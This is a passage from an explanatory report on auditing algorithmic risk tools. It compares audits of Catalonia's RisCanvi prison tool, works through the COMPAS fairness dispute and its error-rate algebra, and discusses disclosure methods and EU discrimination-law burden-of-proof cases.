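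The interviews are good evidence that some prisoners and staff do not understand the tool, but they do not show how many. The 5% figure has the same weakness as the similar one for VioGén: staff may leave a rating unchanged because they agree with it. It also seems to conflict with another of Eticas' criticisms, that RisCanvi fails to reduce discretion. Both could be true if staff use their discretion earlier, when they decide how to answer the 43 questions.

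The statistical claims are harder to assess because Eticas' summary of the audit gives no AUC or error rates. An odd correlation between two risk factors does not show that the final score predicts badly. Eticas also said RisCanvi breaches the AI Act's rules on transparency and human oversight, but those rules did not apply in 2024 and still don't.

*Announcing the Results of the First DIVERSIFAIR Audit* (2024), by project partner Women in AI, wrongly says that nobody had scrutinised RisCanvi before Eticas. An outside company had reviewed the algorithm in 2017, and the justice department had already completed its audit.

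According to Desmarais, Andrés Pueyo replied that the tool had changed substantially since 2015 and that the authorities could move the cut-offs to reduce one kind of error, though this would increase the other. Official data make it possible to check both claims.

### The audit with official data

Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (final version, 9 January 2024) is a cooperative audit. Prison officials supplied 174,874 screening and complete assessments from 2010 to 2021, along with records of later incidents in prison. To study reoffending, the auditors used a research file on 3,562 people released in 2015 and followed until 2020, apparently the same people as in Eticas' data.

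The file initially had no risk factors for 855 people, and nobody in it had results from both forms. It became much more useful when officials provided a version with identifiers, which let the auditors fill many of the gaps from prison records. The final data had 2,159 results from the screening form and 2,251 from the complete form, with a single assessment per person on each.

They could also test the current formula for general reoffending, which did not exist in 2015. They rebuilt it from official documents and calculated what rating it would have given each person before release. On more recent assessments, the rebuilt version's results differed from the real system's in fewer than 1% of cases.

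The table shows the results for the complete form, with only a high rating counted as a prediction that the person would reoffend or cause an incident. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the two error rates. For general reoffending it is (93.61% + 18.72%) / 2, or 56%.

| Risk | AUC | FPR | FNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed violence | 0.80 | 12.34% | 51.36% | 68% |
| Violence in prison | 0.75 | 21.48% | 43.87% | 67% |
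| Breach of sentence | 0.64 | 23.70% | 56.00% | 60% |
| Violent reoffending | 0.68 | 9.93% | 72.29% | 59% |
| General reoffending | 0.65 | 6.39% | 81.28% | 56% |

RisCanvi is clearly better at predicting violence in prison over the next six months than at predicting reoffending in the years after release. This matters for parole decisions, which require predicting what someone will do outside prison.

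The auditors also read the source code, but only in the second phase. They found no technical documentation for it, and the department depended on one consultant at an outside supplier to explain or change it. The code also differed from the official description of the algorithm. For breaches of sentence, the screening form's cut-off was 3.20 in the documents but 0.97 in the software. Even so, the form did not give a high rating to anyone who later committed a breach.

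Dribia Data Research reviewed only the algorithm, not how staff answer the questions or what judges do with the ratings. Its auditors watched a demonstration but could not use the tool themselves because no test version existed. The company's three employees wrote the report, but the audit team also included three prison officials, so the audit was not fully independent. The officials do not seem to have suppressed bad news, since the report says plainly that RisCanvi misses most reoffenders.

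### A later test

Singh and Castillo had far more data on what happened after release. Deciding who has reoffended is difficult because someone may return to prison for a crime committed before their previous sentence. They worked with the justice department's researchers to turn the legal rules into a program and checked its results against the official classification of people released from 2010 to 2015. They then applied it to later releases, bringing the total to 17,542 releases.

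For the 1,881 releases from 2019, RisCanvi had a balanced accuracy of 55.3%, a false positive rate of 5.2% and a false negative rate of 84.3%. It identified only about 85 of the roughly 545 people who returned to prison for a new crime within five years. These results are very close to those from the 2015 releases, although the earlier audit also counted people who received community sentences.

This largely answers Andrés Pueyo's first point. He was right that data from 2015 could not show how the formula then in use compared with the new one. But the new formula for general reoffending also performs poorly, on people released in 2015 and on those released in 2019. For violent reoffending, the prisons were still using the weights from 2010 and the cut-offs from 2011.

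The later study is not independent of the justice department either. The department's research centre partly funded it, and Castillo had trained the centre's staff. He was also one of the experts Dribia Data Research interviewed. But the study used a different set of releases and a new method of identifying reoffenders, so the agreement between the two sets of results is still reassuring.

### Better than chance, but not by much

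If RisCanvi assigned risk arbitrarily, as Eticas' criticism suggests, people with high ratings would reoffend no more often than people with low ones. The official data show otherwise. The accuracy and error rates that Dribia Data Research reports for general reoffending imply that about 32.5% of the people assessed with the complete form reoffended. From this, one can work out how often people at each level did so:

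| Rating | Share of people | Share of them who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 59% |
| Medium | 13% | 44% |
| Low | 76% | 27% |

The ratings therefore help predict who will reoffend, and with more than 2,000 people the pattern is far too strong to be chance. But most people get a low rating, including 63% of those who later reoffend. The tool's accuracy is 69.3%, hardly better than the 67.5% it would achieve by never giving anyone a high rating.

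An AUC of 0.65 and a balanced accuracy of 56% may seem to describe different tools, since one is some way above chance and the other close to it. A simple model shows that they can describe the same one. Suppose the scores of reoffenders and of everyone else follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart. Then:

- AUC = Φ(d / √2)
- best possible balanced accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

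Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.65 gives d = 0.54, so the two curves overlap heavily. If the cut-off is high enough that only 6.4% of non-reoffenders exceed it, only about 16% of reoffenders will. The FNR would be 84% and the balanced accuracy 55%, close to the real figures of 81% and 56%.

Andrés Pueyo's second point was about the cut-off. In the same model, the best cut-off would raise balanced accuracy to about 61%. The real data suggest a similar figure. If a medium rating also counts as a prediction of reoffending, the FNR falls from 81% to 63%, the FPR rises from 6% to 17%, and balanced accuracy reaches 60%. So the high cut-off explains why RisCanvi misses so many reoffenders, but a lower one would not make it a good predictor.

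The screening form also supports this explanation. Its balanced accuracy for general reoffending is 64%, higher than the complete form's, even though it uses 33 fewer factors. Its AUC is only slightly higher, at 0.68, but its cut-off is much lower, so it flags 60% of reoffenders and 31% of people who don't reoffend. The two forms cover somewhat different groups of prisoners, so the comparison is rough.

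Dribia Data Research's published summary describes RisCanvi's AUCs as comparable to those of tools abroad, citing 0.70 for COMPAS, the American score that ProPublica investigated, and about 0.75 for OASys, which British prisons use. This is fair for violence in prison and self-directed violence, but generous for general reoffending, where RisCanvi's AUC of 0.65 is below both. Matching COMPAS would not show that a tool is accurate enough to influence someone's release.

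The AUC for violent reoffending fell from 0.80 when the designers tested the tool in 2010 to 0.69 in the 2017 review and 0.68 in the latest audit. One likely reason for the drop is that the designers tested the formula on the same data they had used to build it, which tends to overstate a model's performance.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports official results from 2014, which give the tool a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57% when medium and high ratings are counted together. The sensitivity figure means that 77% of reoffenders had been rated medium or high, but the article wrongly says that 77 of every 100 people with those ratings reoffended. The results correspond to a false negative rate of 23%, a false positive rate of 43% and a balanced accuracy of 67%. They don't apply to the current formula for general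 reoffending, which the prisons introduced later.

Better predictions seem possible with the same 43 factors. Singh and Castillo trained several new models on their larger dataset, and all had a balanced accuracy of about 70% on the 2019 releases. A simple points system did almost as well as CatBoost, the more complex machine-learning method that the official audit had recommended.

Their preferred method uses 78 simple models and gives each prisoner the lowest score that any of them produces. Its overall accuracy is about the same as RisCanvi's, but it reduces the FNR from 84% to 31% and raises the FPR from 5% to 28%. Many more people who would not have reoffended would therefore get a high rating, and perhaps lose a chance of parole. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the prisons use the ratings, which balanced accuracy does not measure.

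### Why the findings on bias differ

According to the official audit's summary, the complete form has no serious discriminatory bias by sex, age or nationality, but Singh and Castillo cite the same audit as evidence of "significant false positive rate disparities between nationals and foreigners". The full 87-page report shows how both can be true.

Dribia Data Research compared groups by dividing one group's error rate by the other's, and treated a ratio below 0.8 or above 1.2 as a sign of bias. For general reoffending on the complete form, the false positive rate for foreigners was 0.56 times the rate for Spaniards, meaning that the tool wrongly gave high ratings to Spaniards more often. This ratio is well below 0.8, but the auditors did not count the disparity as discrimination because they defined discrimination as a higher error rate for the historically disadvantaged group. Singh and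 Castillo mention the disparity without saying which group it disadvantages.

The screening form has the opposite disparity in false negatives. Among people who reoffended, it missed foreigners 1.9 times as often as Spaniards, which the summary mentions briefly. Both results would make sense if the formulas tended to score foreigners lower than their actual reoffending would justify. Officials trying to identify risk would see that as a failure, but it would benefit a foreign prisoner applying for parole.

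The audit also checked only false negatives on the screening form and only false positives on the complete form. The reason given was that a wrongly low screening result can stop someone from getting a complete assessment, while a wrongly high complete result can lead to unnecessary restrictions. This is sensible, but it left false negatives on the complete form untested for bias. Singh and Castillo tested both kinds of error. On the 2019 releases, the largest difference between any two groups was 7.5 percentage points for the false positive rate and 15.0 points for the false negative rate. They do not name the groups.

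Ratios and percentage-point gaps can also lead to opposite verdicts, as these invented figures show:

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 4% | 7% | 1.75 | 3 points |
| FNR | 76% | 91% | 1.20 | 15 points |

An auditor who allows a ratio of up to 1.2 would find bias in the false positives but not the false negatives, while one who allows a gap of up to five points would find the reverse.

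The real figures are similar. If a third of the people assessed were foreigners, as in Singh and Castillo's data, the ratio of 0.56 would correspond to FPRs of about 4.2% for foreigners and 7.5% for Spaniards, a gap of only 3.3 points. By contrast, a 15-point gap around an average FNR of 84.3% gives a ratio between 1.18 and 1.22, so it might pass the official audit's test. But it also means the tool identified reoffenders in one group at a rate at least about twice that in the other.

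Some of the official audit's ratios are also uncertain because there were only about 100 false positives for general reoffending on the complete form. People under 30 had a ratio of 1.20, right at the limit, but with so few cases this could easily be due to chance. The ratio of 0.56 for foreigners is probably too far from 1 to be due to chance.

Women in AI's account of Eticas' findings emphasised the concern that factors a prisoner cannot change produce bias against people from difficult backgrounds. That concern remains unsettled, because neither of the studies with official data compared error rates for richer and poorer prisoners. The official audit found that, for all five risks, the complete form tended to give more wrongly high ratings to people convicted of property crimes. Property crime is only a rough proxy for poverty, but this result and the points the tool adds for a lack of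 money make Eticas' concern worth testing directly.

### What each audit could see

The two audits overlapped mainly in their data on people released in 2015. Each also had evidence that the other lacked:

| Part of the system | Eticas | Dribia Data Research |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and outcomes | Public data on people released in 2015 | The same releases linked to prison records, and incidents in prison from 2010 to 2021 |
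| Software | No access | Source code, weights and the cut-offs actually in use |
| Professionals' use of the tool | Interviews about training, trust and understanding | Interviews with officials and experts, and a demonstration |
| Prisoners' experience | Interviews about whether they knew of their rating and could challenge it | Not studied |
| Bias | Risk factors and public records | Error rates by sex, age, nationality and type of crime |

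Eticas, auditing from outside, said that the public had too little information about how RisCanvi works. The auditors with access strengthened that criticism when they found that the department itself lacked documentation, including any record of how the 2017 formulas had been trained. They recommended publishing the code and suitably anonymised data, and reporting on accuracy and bias at least every six months.

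Both audits left important questions unanswered. The prison database did not link RisCanvi's ratings to the measures staff took in response, so the auditors could not tell how many people with high ratings stayed out of trouble because someone had helped or restrained them. Neither audit measured whether the ratings change judges' parole decisions. Singh and Castillo did not study this either, and say that anyone who replaces the model should test whether it helps staff make more accurate decisions.

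## How to reconcile conflicting findings

When two audits disagree, as the two on RisCanvi seemed to, auditors have little official guidance on what to do next. ISO's draft *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), published in final form in May 2026 (ISO, 2026), tells auditors to report any unresolved disagreement with the organisation they are auditing and says that evidence should be verifiable. Its principles are meant to help independent auditors reach similar conclusions, but they don't explain what to do when auditors disagree. The guidelines are also written for management systems, such as a company's quality controls.

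Galdon Clavell's checklist includes discussing inconsistencies with the development team, but this is little help when two audit teams disagree. *Can AI be Auditable?* lists the lack of standardised tools and metrics among the field's main problems. The steps below therefore combine ordinary statistical and auditing practices and are not an official method.

1. Write both findings as claims about a stated quantity. Nobody can check "the tool is biased" against "the tool is fair". But anyone with the records can check the claim that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool labelled 45% of one group high risk and 23% of another.
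2. Align the claims. They should refer to the same population, period, version of the system, outcome, cut-off, measure and unit.
3. Recompute one audit's measure on the other's data. If the results match, the auditors agree on the facts and probably disagree about which measure matters. If they don't, one dataset may be incomplete or someone may have made a mistake.
4. Name the disagreement that remains, and say whether it concerns a fact or a value.
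5. If it concerns a fact, request the smallest disclosure that would settle it.

It is easy to overlook whether an audit examined the model, the technology around it or the whole decision process. Staff can introduce a disparity that the model does not have. In the VioGén audit, Eticas conflated the model with the decision process when it treated judges' protection orders as evidence of the algorithm's scores.

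### COMPAS: two sets of figures from the same records

The dispute over COMPAS, an American risk score, is a good test of these steps. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, and its developer, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain two years of scores from Broward County, Florida. It matched people scored before trial with their later criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk".

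ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind this table:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| FPR: non-reoffenders labelled higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| FNR: reoffenders labelled low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
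| PPV: higher-risk labels that proved right | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| All labels that proved right | 2,359 of 3,696 (64%) | 1,644 of 2,454 (67%) |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label, while among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have a low-risk label.

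Northpointe emphasised the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of high-risk labels that prove right. The PPV was similar for both groups, so the label meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. In a passage that ProPublica quotes, Northpointe called the difference in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different scores. In *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, Equivant, the company also accused ProPublica of statistical errors that led to "a false conclusion of racial bias".

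Aligning the two claims shows how little they differed in other respects:

| What to align | The COMPAS dispute |
|---|---|
| Population | Northpointe reanalysed ProPublica's own data |
| Period | Both used a two-year follow-up |
| Version | Both used the scores that the county had recorded |
| Outcome | Both counted new arrests, which are not the same as new crimes |
| Cut-off | ProPublica counted medium and high scores; Northpointe objected to including medium |
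| Measure | ProPublica chose the error rates; Northpointe chose the PPV |
| Unit | Both tested the score, not the judges' decisions |

ProPublica could settle the argument about the cut-off by recalculating. When it counted only high scores, the false positive rate was 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap between the two rates fell from 21 percentage points to 11, but their ratio rose from about two to about three, so the higher cut-off did not remove the disparity.

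Even ProPublica sometimes misstated what its percentages measured. In its reply to the company, it wrote that 45% of Black "higher risk" defendants had been misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. Those figures are the percentages of defendants who did not reoffend but had been labeled higher risk, out of all who did not reoffend. Among defendants labeled higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the misclassification rate ProPublica described was higher for white defendants.

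ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes a similar mistake when it says that, among defendants with higher scores, white defendants are more likely to reoffend than Black defendants. ProPublica's own positive predictive values show the opposite. The response relies on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a label changes the odds of reoffending, not how high the odds are afterwards.

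### Why the three measures cannot all match

Could a better-designed score have satisfied both sides? Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that it could not have matched the two groups on all three measures, because their base rates differed. The proof needs only a little algebra. In a group of N people, let p be the base rate, the share who reoffend. Then:

- correct high-risk labels = N × p × (1 − FNR)
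- wrong high-risk labels = N × (1 − p) × FPR

The PPV is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, so the ratio of wrong labels to correct ones is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Therefore:

[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's counts necessarily fit it exactly. The FPR is 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 ≈ 45% for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 ≈ 23% for white defendants.

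If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two terms are equal, so a difference in p must produce a difference in FPR. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the identity with base rates of 50% and 30%. The table below applies those rates to two invented groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B with A's PPV and FNR | Group B with A's FPR and FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
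| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 200 | 120 | 280 |
| PPV | 60% | 60% | 39% |
| FNR | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| FPR | 40% | 17% | 40% |

The remaining option, giving group B the same PPV and FPR as group A, is impossible. It would take 280 wrong labels and 420 correct ones, but only 300 people in group B reoffend.

A tool can have equal error rates across groups and equally accurate high-risk labels only if the groups' base rates are equal or it never wrongly labels anyone high risk. Neither was true of COMPAS. If its error rates for white defendants had matched those for Black defendants, only 51% of its higher-risk labels for white defendants would have been correct, compared with 63% for Black defendants. An operator could make error rates more equal by setting a different cut-off for each group, but then two people with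 the same score could get different labels because of their race.

### What the identity leaves open

The identity shows that both sets of figures can be correct, and that no adjustment to the cut-offs could have made all three measures equal. It doesn't show that a disparity as large as COMPAS's was unavoidable. In the invented example, a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% produce FPRs of 40% and 17% for the two groups. A more accurate tool, with a PPV of 90% and an FNR of 10%, would have FPRs of 10% and 4%. A developer who blames different base rates for a disparity should therefore also have to explain why the tool isn't more accurate.

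The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, rates of 51% and 39% exaggerate the difference in offending. Equal PPVs would then show only that the label predicted arrest equally well for both groups. Recalculating with the same arrest records cannot resolve this, so auditors would need other evidence, such as surveys of offending or data on how police treat similar conduct.

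The remaining question is whose errors matter, which is a value judgement. A judge sees the label without knowing what the defendant will do, so the judge can reasonably want it to mean the same thing for everyone. A defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of being labelled by mistake. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

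Chouldechova argues that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and that the harm depends on how people use the score. Suppose a higher-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence. With ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 12 × (0.4485 − 0.2345), or about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. If the label instead led to useful help, the same difference would favour Black defendants. There is a strong case for giving the false positive rate a lot of weight in detention decisions, because a false positive can detain someone who would not have reoffended.

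*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) describes another way to make the measures match. In its model, people adjust their behaviour to the consequences of a label. An institution first equalises the error rates, partly by changing some labels at random, and then adjusts the penalties or rewards until both groups behave alike. The base rates become equal and the conflict disappears. But this replaces one kind of unequal treatment with another, because two people with the same label may now face different penalties if they belong to different groups.

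### An error that neither side noticed

ProPublica published its data, which allowed Barenstein (2019) to repeat the analysis in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* and find a substantial error. ProPublica's records ended around 1 April 2016, so it should have included only people scored by 1 April 2014, who could be followed for two full years. It correctly left out people scored later who had not reoffended, but kept 998 who had.

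Correcting this changes some measures much more than others:

| | Black defendants, original | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, original | White defendants, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| FPR | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

Removing the 998 extra reoffenders doesn't change the false positive rate, which uses only people who did not reoffend. The false negative rate hardly changes, because the 998 had similar scores to the other reoffenders. The positive predictive value falls for both groups, because many of the 998 had been counted as correctly labeled higher-risk.

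Correcting ProPublica's mistake therefore left its main finding intact and somewhat weakened Northpointe's. The difference between the two PPVs grew from 3.8 percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level, to 6.0 points, which was significant. On the corrected data, a higher-risk label was less likely to prove right for a white defendant than for a Black one. COMPAS therefore had a racial disparity even on the measure its developer preferred, though it was much smaller than the disparity in error rates.

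Northpointe had missed the error when it reanalysed the file. Opposing sides can easily make the same mistake if they use the same dataset, so auditors who recompute a result should also check how the data were put together. They could start by plotting the number of people with and without the outcome by date, which is how Barenstein found the problem.

### Asking for the smallest useful disclosure

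Auditors may not need the whole database once they have narrowed a dispute to one fact. To settle a disagreement about error rates, an operator could publish four counts for each group at the agreed cut-off: correct and incorrect high-risk labels, and correct and incorrect low-risk labels. Eight such counts were enough to calculate every figure in the first COMPAS table.

Small counts can reveal something about an individual, particularly in a small prison or a rare group. An operator can reduce this risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. The noise can be small because adding or removing one person changes only one of the four counts, by one. At one common setting, its standard deviation is about 1.4 people per count. This would typically change the FPR for white defendants in the COMPAS data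 by about 0.1 percentage points. In a group with only 20 non-reoffenders, however, the change would typically be about 7 points, which could hide the disparity the auditors wanted to measure.

More detailed data does not necessarily make an audit more accurate. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting healthcare coverage. They compared summary statistics with individual records and found that removing or anonymising parts of the records could greatly increase the error in estimates of disparities. Auditors may therefore learn more from accurate summary statistics than from individual records that the operator has heavily altered. But summary statistics are useful only for the questions the auditors thought to ask, and someone still has to check that the operator calculated them correctly.

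Zaccour and colleagues also suggest that better access could have prevented disputes like the one over COMPAS. This seems doubtful for the main dispute, since both sides had the same table and disagreed about which row mattered. Better access would have helped more with ProPublica's separate finding that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. ProPublica did not know exactly how COMPAS used these factors, and Northpointe argued that ProPublica's statistical model was wrong.

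### Rerunning an analysis on confidential data

If totals are not enough, auditors can rerun an analysis without taking the data away, for example in a secure data room. Approved researchers work with the records there on a controlled computer, and staff check any results before releasing them. The researchers can explore the data and follow up unexpected results, but may have to accept restrictions on what they publish.

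Another option is for the outside auditors to write a program using invented records in the same format as the real ones. Both sides check the program and settle the definitions, cut-off and tests before the operator runs it on the real data, ideally in front of a regulator or another independent witness. The operator releases the output whatever the result.

The auditors should first run the program on their own data and confirm that it reproduces their original result. If it then gives a different result on the operator's data, they know the program isn't the reason. They should also check the number of records against published totals and look in the operator's data for a few people whose records they already have, because the operator could run the program unaltered on an incomplete file.

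Synthetic data, which imitate the statistical patterns in real records, are useful for writing the program but risky to use in the final run. Zaccour and colleagues note that generating such data can remove unusual cases, which are more likely to come from minorities. An audit of synthetic data might therefore miss the people it was meant to protect.

In their 2026 study of RisCanvi, Singh and Castillo came close to the agreed-code approach. They developed their program for identifying reoffenders with the justice department's researchers, which removed one possible source of disagreement before they calculated any error rates.

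An expert witness has inspected COMPAS under strict confidentiality rules imposed by its owners. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites the case, *Flores v. Stanford*, a 2021 case in a federal court in New York. Such an inspection can give a court evidence that the company would never publish. But outsiders cannot repeat it, and the expert may not have much time during a trial.

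### Weighing evidence that nobody can share

Sometimes the operator won't release totals or run anyone's code, so readers can't test two conflicting findings against each other. Four considerations can help readers judge them.

When audits conflict, it matters how independent both the auditors and their data are. An auditor whom the operator pays or employs has a reason to be lenient, and a campaign group may have a reason to be harsh. Audits that use the same data can also share its errors. Many researchers reused ProPublica's file, so their work did not independently confirm its base rates, even if they had no ties to ProPublica.

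The operator often has more complete data, since it may have a record of every case. But a large dataset can still omit relevant people, as the links dataset did when it left out half of Facebook's American users. Missing cases matter only if they could change the particular result in question. ProPublica's 998 extra reoffenders greatly changed the base rate but did not affect the false positive rate.

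Evidence is more direct when fewer assumptions separate it from the claim. Bekavac and Mayer observe that studies of a platform's outputs reveal its effects but little about the mechanisms behind them. Outputs are therefore more direct evidence than code that a system treats people differently, while code is more direct evidence of why.

Even when a company cooperates fully, auditors may have only indirect evidence, which can show that a control exists but not that it gives users any real influence. Solarova and Pecher found that auditors of recommender systems could confirm that users had changed their settings, but could not measure how much this affected later recommendations. TikTok's auditors said they could not tell whether changes to its recommender had worked properly throughout the audit period.

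Replicability means that someone else can repeat the work. An audit with a known, corrected error can be more trustworthy than one that nobody has been able to check. Outsiders found ProPublica's data error only because ProPublica had published its data. Northpointe kept its model and the data used to build it secret, so outsiders could not look for similar mistakes there.

How much each of these considerations matters depends on the claim, so turning them into a points system would be a mistake. An auditor's ten verified cases can be better evidence of whether a harm exists than an operator's million records, but usually not of how common it is.

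A finding of harm still stands when the system passes a test of something else. COMPAS labelled a similar share of Black and white defendants correctly, but that didn't help the Black defendants it wrongly labelled higher risk. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, notes that hiring audits can satisfy New York City's law while giving an incomplete picture of bias. When one audit finds that a system complies with a rule and another finds that it hurts people, the operator should have to respond directly to the finding of harm.

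### How interviews and statistics bear on each other

Interviews and statistics often seem to conflict because they describe different parts of the process. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that auditors tend to put the two side by side "without dialogue or interaction". A better approach is to use each to test the other.

Interviews can help researchers interpret data. In the Uber audit, conversations with drivers helped researchers notice that a field in the company's files had temporarily changed meaning. The VioGén interviews suggested that some answers in the police database could be wrong because women had given them while in shock. A test for missing data would not detect such errors.

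Auditors can also interview people who are absent from the records. Galdon Clavell and colleagues imagine a company with such a bad reputation for hiring women that only very strong female candidates apply. The company then makes sure it accepts the same share of female and male applicants, so its acceptance rates look fair even though women have to meet a higher standard. Interviews with women who decided not to apply could explain why, and the auditors could then compare the qualifications of the women and men the company hired.

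Statistics can show whether a reported problem is common. In an invented example, 9 of 30 prisoners tell auditors that nobody interviewed them before the prison calculated their risk score, but the prison's records show an interview in 98% of cases. Both could be true if a support group chose the 30 because they had complaints. Or staff may be recording interviews that never happened. The auditors could investigate by asking 100 prisoners chosen at random, since further analysis of the prison's records would not show which explanation is right. If about 30 said they had not been interviewed, the records would be in serious doubt. If only two did, the original 30 were probably unusual, although their cases would still need investigating.

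A lack of complaints is weaker evidence of fair treatment than it seems, because few people complain about a score they don't know they have. Many of the prisoners Eticas interviewed did not know their RisCanvi rating. If the statistics show a disparity that nobody mentions in interviews, auditors should first ask whether the people affected could have noticed it. A driver can see their own pay fall, but a defendant has no way to see that people of another race who go on to behave the same way would have received a lower score.

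## How outside findings lead to inspection from inside

An operator can usually refuse an outside auditor, as Spain's interior ministry in effect did over VioGén, but refusing a court is much harder. EU discrimination law is especially useful to outsiders because, once they produce enough evidence, the operator must prove that its system does not discriminate, which it can rarely do without explaining how the system works.

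### How the burden of proof shifts

In most lawsuits, the claimant has to prove the claim, but in EU discrimination cases the claimant only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that there was none. The rule covers grounds such as sex, age and ethnic origin, so it would not help someone whose only complaint was that a tool is inaccurate.

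In an early case, *Handels- og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark / Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening, en nombre de Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice considered pay at Danfoss, a Danish company. Danfoss paid everyone in a pay grade the same basic wage, then added individual supplements based mainly on flexibility, training and seniority. Workers knew their total pay, but not how the company had applied these criteria to them.

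A union brought a claim on behalf of two women and showed that men in their pay grades earned more on average. In 1985 a Danish arbitration board rejected the claim because the figures covered too few workers. The union tried again with pay data for 157 workers from 1982 to 1986, which showed that men earned 6.85% more on average. The board then asked the Court of Justice what each side had to prove.

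The court reasoned that a woman at Danfoss could compare only average pay, because the company kept everything else hidden. If averages were not enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer, she would have no effective way to enforce her right to equal pay. *How to establish a presumption of discrimination* (Sand, 2021) quotes the resulting rule. If a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows, for "a relatively large number of employees", that women earn less on average than men, the employer must prove that its pay practice is not discriminatory.

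To win the case, Danfoss had to show how it applied its pay criteria, which the court noted would make the pay system transparent. The union did not need a right to see the company's files, because Danfoss would have to open them itself.

The court also explained how an employer could defend each criterion. If "flexibility" meant willingness to work at different times and places, it could disadvantage women with family duties, but Danfoss could justify it by showing that it mattered for the specific job. Danfoss could justify a training criterion in the same way. If "flexibility" meant good work and women consistently scored lower, the court said the employer must have misused the criterion, since women's work could not be worse in general. Seniority needed no special justification.

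A court could examine the variables in a hiring algorithm in a similar way. If the algorithm gave applicants extra points for being available at night and this put women at a disadvantage, the employer would have to show that the job involved night work.

### How much evidence is enough

The court did not say how many employees count as "relatively large", though the Danish board had suggested 100 as an example. The court also did not require a test of statistical significance. National courts decide whether the evidence is sufficient, so an auditor can't know the threshold in advance.

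Whether a pay gap of 6.85% could be due to chance depends on how much pay varied, which is not included in the judgment. If half of the 157 workers were women, the gap would be significant at the usual 5% level as long as the standard deviation of pay was below about 22% of the average. A standard deviation that small seems likely if the workers had the same basic wage.

An auditor would learn much less from the same number of people if the system gave yes-or-no answers. Suppose 157 people, half of them women, apply for jobs through a hiring tool that accepts a quarter of them. The gap between the acceptance rates for men and women would have to be nearly 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. An auditor who showed a court a 10-point gap from a sample this size might fail for the same reason the union did in 1985.

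Getting the sample can be harder than analysing it. Danfoss's workers had a union that could compile their pay, and Uber's drivers had Worker Info Exchange. But job applicants usually don't know who else applied, so they can't compare themselves with the person who got the job. Each may have only a rejection letter.

The Danfoss rule applies to systems that are "totally" lacking in transparency, so an employer that publishes a partial explanation of its algorithm could argue that the rule does not apply. The claimant might then have to do more than compare averages, although the explanation could also give them more information to use.

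### When the operator refuses to disclose

In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a single applicant's problem. Galina Meister, a Russian national born in 1961, had a systems engineering degree that Germany recognised as equivalent to a German one. Speech Design advertised for an experienced software developer. Meister applied twice, and the company rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation.

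Meister suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin. She sued for compensation and asked for the file of the person the company had hired, to show that she was better qualified. Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the Court of Justice whether she was entitled to this information and whether a court could presume discrimination if the company withheld it.

The Court of Justice held that she had no right to the information, or even to know whether the company had hired anyone. But a refusal to grant *any* access could be one of the facts that support a presumption of discrimination. National courts must ensure that an employer's silence does not defeat the purpose of the law. The German court could also consider that Speech Design had not invited her to an interview even though it did not dispute her qualifications. The Court of Justice added that countries may allow claimants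 to use statistical evidence.

An operator's silence therefore helps a claimant who already has other evidence, but it probably isn't enough by itself. The operator could weaken the argument by disclosing something of little value, since it would no longer have refused all access. A claimant can make this harder by asking in writing for a few specific facts, such as how many women and men applied and how many of each the tool rejected.

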